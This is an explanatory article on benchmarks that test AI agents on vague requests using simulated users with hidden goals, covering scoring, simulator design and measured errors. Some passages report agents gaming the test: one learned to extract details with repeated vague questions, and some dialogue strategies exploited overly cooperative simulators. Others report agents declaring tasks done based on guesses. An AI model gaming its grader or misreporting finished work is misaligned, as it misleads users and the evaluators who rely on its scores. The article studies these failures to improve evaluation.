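# Simulated users with hidden intents as ground truth for ambiguous agent tasks

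## How a hidden-intent test works

An AI agent is a system, now almost always built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling software tools or by writing and running code. People often give agents short, incomplete instructions, and a hidden-intent test measures how well an agent copes with them. The experimenters first write down exactly what the user wants, then withhold part of it from the agent. The agent can ask questions of a simulated user, a program (usually another language model) that plays the person and has the full description. When the agent has finished, the experimenters compare its work with that description. Since 2024, researchers have built many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method) this way.

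Without a hidden intent to check against, vague tasks are hard to grade. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Locate the best yoga class in my city", which leaves out both the city and what "best" means. An agent might return the cheapest class or the nearest, and either would reasonably fit the request. An outsider who reads the record afterwards can check that the class exists, but not that it is the one the user had in mind. The paper uses the term "fake success" for work that looks finished but misses what the user wanted.

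*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The language models it tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did no better than small ones. However, real queries have no answer key, because the user is no longer available to supply the missing information and nobody else can do so with authority.

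### Two ways to fix the intent

In a hidden-intent test, the simulated user has a private goal, written in advance, and reveals only part of it in the opening message. It is hard to write a goal that settles everything the score depends on. If a customer's goal names no payment card, the simulated user may choose different cards in different runs, and the answer key can match only one of them. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used trial runs to reword each customer's goal until only one outcome was correct.

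The other remedy starts with a complete task whose correct answer is known, and deletes details from it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this to software bug reports, because reports that were vague to begin with had no verified full version to score against. Zhang and colleagues did it to everyday queries in two steps. For example, they took a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications and first removed the verb, so that the agent had no clear instruction to summarise. They then removed the format and the focus, which left "Help me work on this article". The researchers keep a list of everything they removed, which is the hidden part of the intent.

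Deleting a detail from a task doesn't always make the task ambiguous. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34. Without the age range, it becomes a request for all users, which is clear but has a different right answer, so an agent that does it correctly is marked as failing. Other deletions make no difference because any competent agent can fill the gap from context. Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each trimmed task and sorted the tasks by the results. Of 233 candidates made from a benchmark of office work, agents failed 146 every time, had varying outcomes on 54 and had no trouble with 15. The remaining 18 had turned into new tasks, so the researchers discarded them.

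The record of deletions can also be used just to score whether the agent should have asked a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a set-up that removes words such as "black" or "leather" from half of the shopping instructions and leaves the other half unchanged. Knowing which half a task belongs to is enough for this score.

### The parts

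The hidden intent *g* consists of the goal, preferences and details that define what the user wants. The opening request *x* reveals part of *g*. The agent and the simulated user then exchange questions and answers in a conversation *h* before the agent produces a result *y*, such as a booking or a repaired program. The score V(*g*, *y*) measures how well the result fits the intent. It may be 1 for a fit and 0 for anything else, or it may give partial credit.

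Each party sees something different. The agent sees *x* and *h* but never *g*. The simulated user sees *g* and the conversation, and the scorer compares *y* with *g*. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat the same situation as an assistance game, a cooperative game in which user and assistant share one reward but only the user starts out knowing the intent behind it. They also subtract a cost for the user's trouble in reading questions and writing answers. With a cost *c* for each of *n* questions, the agent's net score is

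V(*g*, *y*) − *c* × *n*.

The test also has a disclosure rule, which determines when the simulated user reveals a piece of *g*. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only if the agent's question matches it in meaning, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, includes a request to pay back a friend who bought two show tickets. The friend's name and the amount, 85 dollars, are hidden. When the agent asks which friend, it gets only the name and has to ask again for the amount.

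### A table for Friday

Suppose the opening request *x* is "book a table for Friday". The hidden intent *g* adds three requirements: the party is six people, one of them is vegan, and the meal should cost at most 30 dollars a head. Let V be the share of these requirements that the booking meets, and let each question lower the score by 0.05.

One agent guesses, and books a table for two at a pizzeria that charges 40 dollars and happens to have a vegan pizza. It gets the diet right by luck but the party size and budget wrong. A second agent asks whether the user would rather sit inside or outside. The goal doesn't include a seating preference, so the simulated user expresses none, and the agent makes the same booking as the first. A third agent asks how many people are coming, learns that there are six, and books a larger table at the same pizzeria. If it also asks about diet and budget, it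 can find a cheaper place with vegan dishes.

| Agent | Requirements met | V | V minus cost of questions | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | diet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Asks about seating | diet | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Asks about party size | diet, party size | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Asks about party size, diet and budget | all three | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1 |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the choice of V. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the agent that asked one good question scores no higher than the one that asked about the terrace.

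These scores depend on *g*, which the agent doesn't know when it decides whether to ask, but it can estimate how much an answer would be worth. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected score of the best action after the answer, minus the expected score of the best action now. Suppose the agent gives a party of two a 50% chance, four 30% and six 20%. Booking for two has a 50% chance of earning the third of a point for party size, so its expected score on that item is about 0.17. With an answer, the agent would be certain to earn the full 0.33. The question is therefore worth about 0.17, well above the 0.05 penalty for asking, so the agent should ask. Agents that made this calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of the paper's 20 conditions.

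A question about a real part of *g* is still useless if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. For example, if every restaurant with a free table on Friday serves vegan food, asking about diet reduces the agent's uncertainty but doesn't change the booking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raise this objection to methods that pick whichever question reduces uncertainty most.

The disclosure rule can also distort the score. If an agent only ever asks, "Is there anything else you'd like to tell me?", an obliging simulated user will reveal the party size, then the diet, then the budget, and the agent will score full marks on V without having noticed that anything was missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that this happened in training, where the agent soon settled into repeating such vague questions. The remedy was to train with a stricter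 simulated user.

A simulated user may break even strict instructions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the simulated user was told to give one detail at a time. An audit of 667 answers to one trained assistant found that 31% contained two or more hidden details, though the assistant had asked about nearly all of those details, at least by topic.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these behaviours. Its tasks include moving a family dinner to a new time that appears in none of the user's apps. Twelve models made 18,000 attempts at tasks that depended on information from the user. In 29.5% of the attempts, the agent finished without consulting the user. Only 4.7% of those succeeded, mostly because a default choice matched the answer key or the apps held a clue. When the user replied at least once, 50.5% of attempts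 succeeded. Part of that gap may come from stronger models asking more often, since consultation rates ranged from under half to 96% depending on the model. Consulting the user also did not always mean asking for the missing information. The researchers read 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5, and 22 requested it. Some of the other eight reported the task done based on a guess.

### Where the score comes from

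For a restaurant booking, a short program can compute V by looking up the reservation. For a software task, unit tests can compute V by running the code and checking that it gives the expected output. SWE-bench, the best-known collection of such tasks, consists of real problem reports ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives a report and the code as it was before the project fixed the problem, and it succeeds if its own fix passes tests that it never sees.

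For results that cannot be checked mechanically in this way, such as an email, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that reads the work and rates it against written criteria. A judge that can read *g* can compare the work with it, while a judge that cannot is in the same position as the outsider with the yoga class. Experimenters who know *g* can measure how often the second kind of judge is wrong. This design is called sandwiching in the literature on AI oversight.

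Model judges also add noise. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one judge-scored benchmark 23 times with the same agent and got totals between 57.9% and 76.8%. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, so the judge accounts for only some of that spread. Tighter set-ups do better. Yang and colleagues took the majority of three judge verdicts, and human reviewers agreed with it in 92% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the type of check.

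### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People can read too much into a good result on a hidden-intent test because they tend to treat three separate claims as one: the experimenter knows the intent, the simulated user behaves like a person, and the score predicts success with people.

The experimenter knows the hidden intent *g* because they wrote it or cut it out of a longer text. But they still have to turn *g* into a working V, and people get this wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them. In one task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the user cancels two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the answer key listed $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. In another task, a user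 asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The agent passed the test because the answer key specified an unchanged database.

Software tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that a strong model often failed, taken from a 500-problem version of SWE-bench that experts had already screened. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Even if every other problem were sound, about one in six of the full set would be defective. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentions. This kind of flaw is especially damaging in a hidden-intent test, because asking questions cannot reveal a requirement that is in the key but missing from *g*.

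OpenAI first recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Benchmarks made by deletion inherit any flaws in the original tasks. Pu and colleagues kept only the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that each of three models had fully solved at least once. This filter should remove most tests that no honest solution can pass, but it doesn't remove tests that are too lax.

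A simulated user may not behave like a person, and some were never designed to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues state that they use theirs to give the agent information under controlled conditions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the user in τ-bench and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with the people.

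The claim about prediction can fail even when a real person talks to the agent. The participants in that study also judged whether the agent had done what they needed. They rated 70.6% of the conversations with a benchmark score of 0 as successful, and 33% of those with a score of 1 as failed or only partly successful. The participants were acting out goals from a card, so these figures are weak evidence about customers with their own goals, but they show a sizeable gap between matching the answer key and satisfying the user. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set of tasks with simulated users, repeating a smaller set with people, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order both times.

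## Goal cards and scripted users in dialogue research before 2023

Simulated users with private goals are older than language models. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers built them for telephone systems that booked flights, found restaurants or looked up bus times. Each system had a dialogue manager, a program that followed a set of rules, called a strategy, to decide at each turn whether to ask a question, check a detail or read out a result. At first, experts wrote strategies by hand and tested them on people. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes this as slow and costly, because each round of testing needed many participants and often left it unclear what to change.

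The alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different moves, receives a reward when a conversation goes well, and learns to favour the moves that bring more reward. Even for a simple task, this takes far more conversations than people can supply. If a flight booking needs four details (origin, destination, date and time), and each can be unknown, heard or confirmed, the conversation can be in 3⁴ = 81 states. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues allowed their system 256 moves, including combinations such as confirming the date while asking for the time. That made 20,736 pairs of state and move to explore, before they ruled out some obviously pointless ones. They ran 100,000 rounds of training for each strategy, while collections of recorded conversations typically held about a thousand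 conversations.

A larger collection of recordings would have helped only in part, because the people in them were reacting to existing systems. Recordings can't show how those people would have reacted to a move that no existing system made, whereas a simulated user can react to any move.

The simplest simulated users were tables of probabilities. For each system move, the table listed how often each reply occurred in recorded dialogues, and the program drew a reply at random in those proportions. Researchers called this a bigram model because each reply depended only on the turn before it. With no memory or goal, the simulated user could ask for a flight to Boston in one turn and to Denver in the next. Later designs added an explicit goal to keep the simulated user consistent, and experimenters could also check the result against that goal.

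### The agenda

The best-known design of this kind came in 2007 from Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. Here it let the system keep a probability for each thing the caller might want.) The state *S* of the simulated user has two parts, an agenda *A* and a goal *G*, and the goal has two parts of its own:

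*S* = (*A*, *G*) and *G* = (*C*, *R*).

*C* is a set of constraints, such as that the bar must serve beer and be in the town centre. *R* is a set of requests for facts the user wants to learn, such as the bar's name and phone number. The agenda lists what the user still has to say. Each item is a dialogue act, the content of an utterance without its wording, such as "inform: area = centre" or "request: phone".

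At the start of a conversation, the program draws a random goal from the system's own database. It turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts these acts on a stack, the agenda, with a goodbye at the bottom. Apart from a tidying step, the program adds and removes acts only at the top. To speak, the simulated user pops (takes off) the top *n* acts. The program draws *n* at random, usually a small number, and a larger *n* makes the simulated user more forthcoming.

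When the system replies, the program pushes one new act onto the stack for each item in the reply, chosen according to the goal. If the system asks about price, the program pushes an act that gives the user's price limit, and if the system gets a detail wrong, it pushes a correction. The program then deletes duplicate acts and any requests that the system has already answered. The goal can also change. If the system reports that nothing matches, for example, the program may drop one of the user's constraints.

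For example, in the restaurant booking from the previous section, the day and the three hidden requirements are the constraints. Suppose the user also wants the restaurant's name and phone number, which appear below with question marks.

| Turn | System's last move | Agenda before the user speaks, top first | Acts popped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greets the caller | Friday; six people; vegan; 30 dollars; name?; phone?; goodbye | Friday |
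| 2 | Repeats the day as Sunday and asks for a price limit | not Sunday but Friday; 30 dollars; six people; vegan; name?; phone?; goodbye | not Sunday but Friday |
| 3 | Accepts Friday and asks how many people | six people; 30 dollars; vegan; name?; phone?; goodbye | six people; 30 dollars; vegan |
| 4 | Names a restaurant that fits | phone?; goodbye | phone? |
| 5 | Gives the number | goodbye | goodbye |

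The system's reply in turn 2 contains two items, so it pushes two acts. The correction is more urgent, so it goes on top, and the price limit stays underneath until turn 3. Schatzmann and colleagues describe this as a simple model of the user's memory. In turn 4, the request for a name is gone because the system has just supplied one.

In turn 3, the simulated user mentions the vegan guest although the system never asked about diet. An agenda has no rule for withholding details until the system asks. The simulated user works down its list whatever the system does, so even a passive system eventually receives every detail. Such a user tests whether the system understands the constraints, keeps track of them and finds a match. The system also has a complete list of the details that could matter, since the goals come from its own database. It never has to detect that a request has left something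 out, which is the main difficulty in an underspecified task.

The researchers set the simulator's probabilities by hand, so they needed no recordings. In training, the system earned 20 points for a completed task, minus one point per turn. Its performance levelled off after roughly 25,000 of the 60,000 simulated conversations. Then 40 people tried the trained system on set tasks, such as finding the address of a cheap Chinese restaurant in the west of a fictitious town. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%), even though the speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%. A strategy learned entirely from a scripted user could therefore work with people. However, the participants were role-playing goals that somebody else had written, and the study didn't compare the strategy with a rival.

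A 2009 version from the same research group, the "hidden agenda" model, learned its probabilities from recorded conversations. This was difficult because a recording contains what the caller said but not the goal or agenda behind it, so the learning method had to infer both. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still used the hidden-agenda simulator as its example of a popular design.

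### Goal cards for people

Researchers also gave written goals to human participants, to test systems and to collect conversations for training them. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) was the largest such collection of its time, with 10,438 written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services in Cambridge. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, a set-up in which a person plays the part of the machine. In *MultiWOZ*, one crowd worker played a tourist and another played a clerk with access to a database.

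A program generated the tourist's goal card by picking constraints at random and turning them into sentences. On one card, the tourist needs a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday, and then a moderately priced restaurant in the same area that serves Australasian food, with a table for the same group at 18:30 on the same day. The website revealed the card gradually during the conversation so that workers wouldn't face all of it at once. In total, 1,249 workers took part, and several could contribute to the same conversation, each reading the earlier turns before continuing it.

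The card therefore takes the place of a person's own wishes. *Where is the context?* (2020), a critique of dialogue datasets, says that the workers "were asked to want to achieve a certain goal". They had no trip to plan, and a bad hotel would not have affected them. Two workers who played the same tourist could keep the goal constant only because it was on the card.

In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), Li, Lipton and colleagues combined the two traditions. They took 280 conversations about cinema tickets from crowd workers, extracted what the customer in each one knew and wanted to find out, and used the results as goals for an agenda-based simulator. The goals therefore reflected combinations of details that people had typed, whereas the 2007 simulator drew its goals from a database. In one goal, a customer in Seattle wants two tickets for *Deadpool* at a particular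 cinema at 9 pm tomorrow. To imitate mistakes in language understanding, the simulator could also drop a detail or change its value before it reached the agent.

### Computing success from the goal

A program can use the stored goal to decide whether a conversation succeeded, but researchers defined success differently. The 2007 study counted any recommendation that met all the constraints as a success. Li and colleagues also required the agent to answer every question in the goal and to finish within a fixed number of turns. In one of their examples, the customer wants three tickets for *10 Cloverfield Lane* tomorrow, and wants to know the cinema and the starting time. A hand-written agent books three tickets for the right film on the right day without naming the cinema or the time. The conversation counts as a failure, though it would have passed under the 2007 rule.

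Budzianowski and colleagues scored the two parts separately. Their Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the system offers something suitable, and their Success rate is the share in which it also supplies all the facts the user asked for. A baseline model reached about 71% on Inform and 61% on Success. On an earlier set of 676 conversations, the same kind of model had reached over 99% and about 74%. These scores do not measure how well the model understood users, because the researchers gave it a correct record of the user's constraints at every turn. The model also replied within recorded conversations, so its replies could not change what the user said next. Budzianowski and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation without live users can mislead.

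Researchers disagreed more about how to score impossible goals. The problem never arose in the 2007 study because every task had a solution. Li and colleagues kept some impossible goals and counted them all as failures, even when the agent correctly told the customer that no ticket was available. They concede that this could be called a success, but argue that the choice makes little difference when comparing algorithms. It does affect what an agent learns from the score, because an agent that truthfully reports that no ticket is available scores no higher than one that books the wrong film.

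MultiWOZ deliberately included some impossible goals. If no restaurant serves Australasian food, the card lists British food as the tourist's second choice. The experimenters decided in advance which compromise the user will accept, so a program can check it.

Black, Burger and colleagues (2011), in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, also had to decide what counted as success, in their case for a bus information line in Pittsburgh. They accepted a correct statement that no bus was running, as well as near misses, such as a stop within 15 minutes' walk or a time within an hour of the one requested. But they were uneasy about scoring this way. If a caller asks for a bus to the airport, a plain "No" may be true, but "No, but there is one two blocks away" is far more useful, and a yes-or-no score treats them as equal. They asked whether success should be a number instead and, if so, how to define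 it. A list of constraints isn't enough to score such cases. If no restaurant can feed six people, one of them vegan, for 30 dollars a head on Friday, the right answer depends on whether the user would rather pay more or go on Saturday, so the goal has to include that preference.

### Strategies that fit only one simulator

By 2005, several groups had reported that strategies learned from simulated users beat strategies written by experts. The groups usually tested a learned strategy on the same simulated user that had trained it, and Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues suspected that this made the strategy look better than it was.

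The researchers built three simulated users from the same 697 recorded conversations between people and flight-booking systems. Besides the bigram model, they built the Levin model, which allowed only sensible pairings of question and reply, and the Pietquin model, which added a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction. They trained a dialogue strategy on each simulated user. A strategy scored 25 points for each of the four flight details the system obtained and another 25 for each it confirmed, minus one point for every system action.

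The strategy learned from the bigram model scored 129.9 when tested on that same simulated user. The best expert-written system had scored 108.2 with real callers. But when the researchers tested the bigram strategy on the Pietquin model, its score fell to 62.9. The strategy had learned to repeat details back without asking a question, such as "Flying to London." The bigram model answers such remarks because people in the recordings had replied to turns that contained them. The Pietquin model often stays silent, since a caller who hears a correct detail has no particular reason to speak, so the strategy wasted many turns waiting for confirmation.

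The failure occurred in only one direction, since strategies trained on the two better models also did well on the bigram model. This suggests that training with a more realistic simulated user produces strategies that transfer.

Testing on a second simulator can't reveal a fault that both share, and all three of these simulators left out the risks of asking for several details at once. A real caller who faces four questions together may misunderstand or hang up, and a speech recogniser is more likely to garble a long answer. The learned strategies could therefore exploit simulated users who were more cooperative than people are. All of the strategies opened by asking for all four details at once. Averaged over the possible states of a conversation, they asked for more than 90% of the missing details in a single turn, against 24% to 43% for the expert-written systems.

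As a partial check, the researchers measured how closely the system's behavior in 643 real recorded conversations matched each learned strategy, and whether closer matches scored higher. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy and 0.16 for the bigram one. Both correlations are weak, but they rank the strategies in the same order as the tests on the better simulators, without using a simulated user for the evaluation.

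Li and colleagues gave a similar warning eleven years later about simulators learned from data. An agent can exploit loopholes in such a simulator to get bad conversations counted as successes, which inflates its score. They considered hand-written rules safer for this reason. The 2005 results give that view only limited support, because the shared fault was an assumption about cooperation that a person writing rules can also make.

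### Recruited callers and real callers

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, tested the other substitute, the person with a goal card. They used the same Pittsburgh bus line, which answered public calls at night and at weekends. They recruited 39 people at the University of Pittsburgh and gave each three scenarios, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 pm. Maps and pictures replaced most of the text so the card wouldn't supply the caller's words. The participants called from a landline in a laboratory, and the researchers compared 102 of their conversations with 200 conversations real callers had over four days.

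The completion rate was 80.7% for the recruited callers and 67% for the real ones, even though one of the recruited callers' three scenarios needed a change of bus, which the system couldn't handle properly. The recruited callers talked more, spoke faster and stayed on the line longer. Real callers interrupted more often, asked for help more often and used the telephone keypad more. One in five of the real callers' opening turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% in the laboratory. Real callers often asked for the times of a bus route they already knew, while recruited callers tended to begin with a place, perhaps because that was what the card showed.

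A call counted as completed if the system had gathered enough information to search its timetable and had reported a result, whether or not it was the result the caller wanted. The researchers could have checked the recruited callers' results against their scenarios, but they had nothing to check the real callers' results against, so they used the weaker measure for both groups. The groups also differed in line quality, background noise and whether the callers had a bus to catch, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap in completion came from having an invented goal. The mix of basic moves, such as giving information or answering yes or no, was similar enough that Ai and colleagues expected either group to be adequate for training simulators that work with dialogue acts, but not simulators of speech.

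Black and colleagues found that the ranking of systems could also change between callers given scenarios and the public. This is a more serious error than a lower score for every system, since researchers mainly want to know which system is best. Callers with scenarios, mostly dialogue researchers from around the world, first tried four systems for the bus line, and the three most stable ones then took calls from the public. People checked the records by hand to decide which calls had given a correct result.

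| System | Callers with scenarios | Real callers |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

System 3 was clearly first in the first test but well behind System 4 in the second, which was with the public. The first test had only 75 to 91 calls per system, and the second had many more. Speech recognition explains much of the reversal. Both systems misheard about 28% of words in the first test, but in the second, System 3's error rate rose to 42.5% and System 4's to 35.7%. System 4 asked for one detail at a time, which probably drew shorter and clearer answers from callers on a noisy street. Researchers in quiet rooms may have spoken clearly however the questions were put, which would explain why the first test didn't show the advantage of System 4's design.

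### From scripts to language models

Li and colleagues noted in 2016 that the field had no accepted measure of how closely a simulated user resembles a person. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* called the gap between simulated and human users the main limitation of training on simulated users. By then, the basic method was well established, but it relied on a short list of details that designers drew up for each subject, so a simulator built for cinema tickets could not be used for repairing software.

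Language models removed that restriction. They can play a customer from a goal written in ordinary prose, as they do in τ-bench, and answer questions that no designer foresaw. However, an agenda can only produce acts that follow from the goal and the simulator's rules, while a language model may depart from both. It also has habits from training that the experimenters didn't write and can't look up in a list of rules. Simulated users also remained too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues report that language models playing customers give most of their information in the opening turns and quietly change course when the agent makes a mistake, whereas people object.

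## Language models as customers with private goals, 2024–2026

In τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, a language model plays a customer who contacts a shop or an airline. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It became one of the most widely used tests of this kind.

Each task begins with a private instruction for the simulated customer. In one retail task, as worded in a later version, Ivan Hernandez has ordered an air purifier and other goods. He wants to know when the order will arrive and, if it hasn't shipped, to cancel the purifier. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Otherwise he will keep everything. He knows his order number but has forgotten his email address.

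The agent sees none of this. It has a written policy, the customer's messages, and 13 tools, six that read the shop's database and seven that change it. The policy requires it to confirm the customer's identity by email or by name and postcode, so here it has to ask for the postcode before looking up the order. Under the policy, customers can't remove a single item from an order, and refunds for cancelled orders go back to the original payment method. If Ivan paid by credit card, the agent should explain this and leave the order unchanged, and it fails the task if it cancels the order.

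When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. In some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for a fact the customer needed, such as a price. The agent can otherwise word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order. Scoring this way takes little effort and is repeatable. But because only one final state is correct, Ivan needs a fallback for each refusal, and few real customers would have worked out so much before getting in touch.

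### Success on every attempt

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, partly because the simulated customer also words things differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

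where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, its pass^1 is 3/4. Four attempts make six pairs, three of which contain no failure, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. The only group of four includes the failed attempt, so pass^4 is 0.

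An average success rate doesn't distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one. If one agent always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, and another solves every task in three attempts out of four, both have a pass^1 of 0.75. But the first agent's pass^4 is also 0.75, while the second's is 0. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. That suits a programmer who can run tests and keep the best attempt, but an airline customer usually gets only one.

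### Labelled gaps and instructions in pieces

The customers in τ-bench mostly know what they want and bring it up themselves. Two other projects from the same period focused on incomplete requests.

The yoga-class request from the first section comes from IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction), a 2024 benchmark by Qian and colleagues. For each request, IN3 records whether it is vague, which details are missing, how much each one matters on a scale of one to three, and some possible answers. The missing city gets a three, since no search can start without it, and the meaning of "best" gets a two. GPT-4 proposed the labels and human annotators revised them. The test set has 108 requests, and the 95 vague ones have 350 missing details in total.

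These labels specify the questions an agent should ask but not the user's answers, so no particular class is right. IN3 can therefore test whether an agent asks about the city, but not whether it finds the right class. The labels also record what annotators thought a user would care about, and another user might care about something else.

In a trial on ten of the requests, GPT-4 asked 24 questions, 16 of which matched a labelled detail. Llama 2, a small open model, asked 23, seven of which matched. Qian and colleagues then trained their own small model, which correctly judged whether a request was vague in over 85% of cases. Calling every test request vague would have been right 88% of the time, so the model's recovery of over 70% of the most important details is better evidence that the training worked.

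*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) starts from complete instructions with known answers, as the deletion methods do, but its simulated user eventually reveals everything. Laban and Hayashi cut each instruction into pieces called shards. In one school arithmetic problem, the task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then supplies at most one more piece per turn. A small language model picks the piece that best fits the conversation and rewords it.

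The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on 600 instructions, which covered programming, database queries, arithmetic, summaries and other tasks. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received an instruction piece by piece instead of all at once. The models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a list, so awkward wording can't explain much of the drop. Scores fell even though, on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, the models could try again after each new piece and succeeded as soon as one attempt was correct.

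Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times per model. The score in a model's best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn helped only somewhat. It raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when the model received the complete instruction.

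The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The test is also narrower than its subject suggests, because the simulated user, like the agenda-based user of 2007, supplies every detail even to an agent that never asks. It therefore measures whether an agent can wait to answer and combine information across turns, but not whether it notices that information is missing.

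### Leaks, inventions and contradictions

A simulated user with a written goal can spoil a test by revealing details it should have withheld until the agent asked, inventing details that aren't in the goal, or acting against the goal. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these errors occur. The benchmark kept the airline and retail tasks from τ-bench and added a telecom domain, in which customers need help with a faulty phone. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and two annotators read each conversation and marked the customer's errors.

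| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations read | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Broke a rule of the conversation, such as turn-taking | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a detail | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Left out a requirement of the goal | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Ended the conversation too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All errors | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| Errors that made the task impossible | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |

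In one airline conversation, the customer's goal required it to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable. When the agent reported that the flight was unavailable, the customer told the agent to look for other flights instead. In a retail conversation, the agent asked for a final confirmation, and the customer confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to make the change.

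Errors like these make an agent look less reliable than it is, and pass^k can magnify the effect. If the simulated customer ruins 12% of attempts at random, a perfect agent's chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.88⁴, or about 0.60. If the errors always hit the same 12% of tasks, its pass^4 is 0.88. The published counts don't show which case is closer to the truth.

The table has no row for leaks, although the simulated customer is instructed to disclose information gradually and wait for the agent to ask. The researchers counted an error as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task. A leak makes the task easier, so it raises the score without changing the critical-error rate. A low critical-error rate therefore shows that the simulated customer seldom prevents the agent from completing the task, but it doesn't measure how often the customer leaks information.

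### A mock phone as a constraint

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to their constraints on the customer's behaviour. The customer has a simulated phone with 30 tools, half for reading its state and half for changing it. In one task, a program switches on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card before the conversation starts. The customer is told only his name, his number, that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours, and that he will consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

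When the agent asks the simulated customer to check the connection, he calls a tool, which returns "Airplane Mode: ON", and he reports this in his own words. When the agent asks him to switch airplane mode off, the tool changes the phone's state, but there is still no signal because the SIM card is loose. Under his prompt, he may use a tool only when the agent asks and must take one action at a time.

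This removes most of the opportunities for error. The customer can't leak the cause of the fault because he doesn't know it. He has little reason to invent a reading because he can look it up, and if he misreports one, the phone's state doesn't change. The final check tests whether the phone is connected, regardless of what he says. In all eight remaining errors, the customer expected a transfer to a human and so ended the conversation before the agent had made it.

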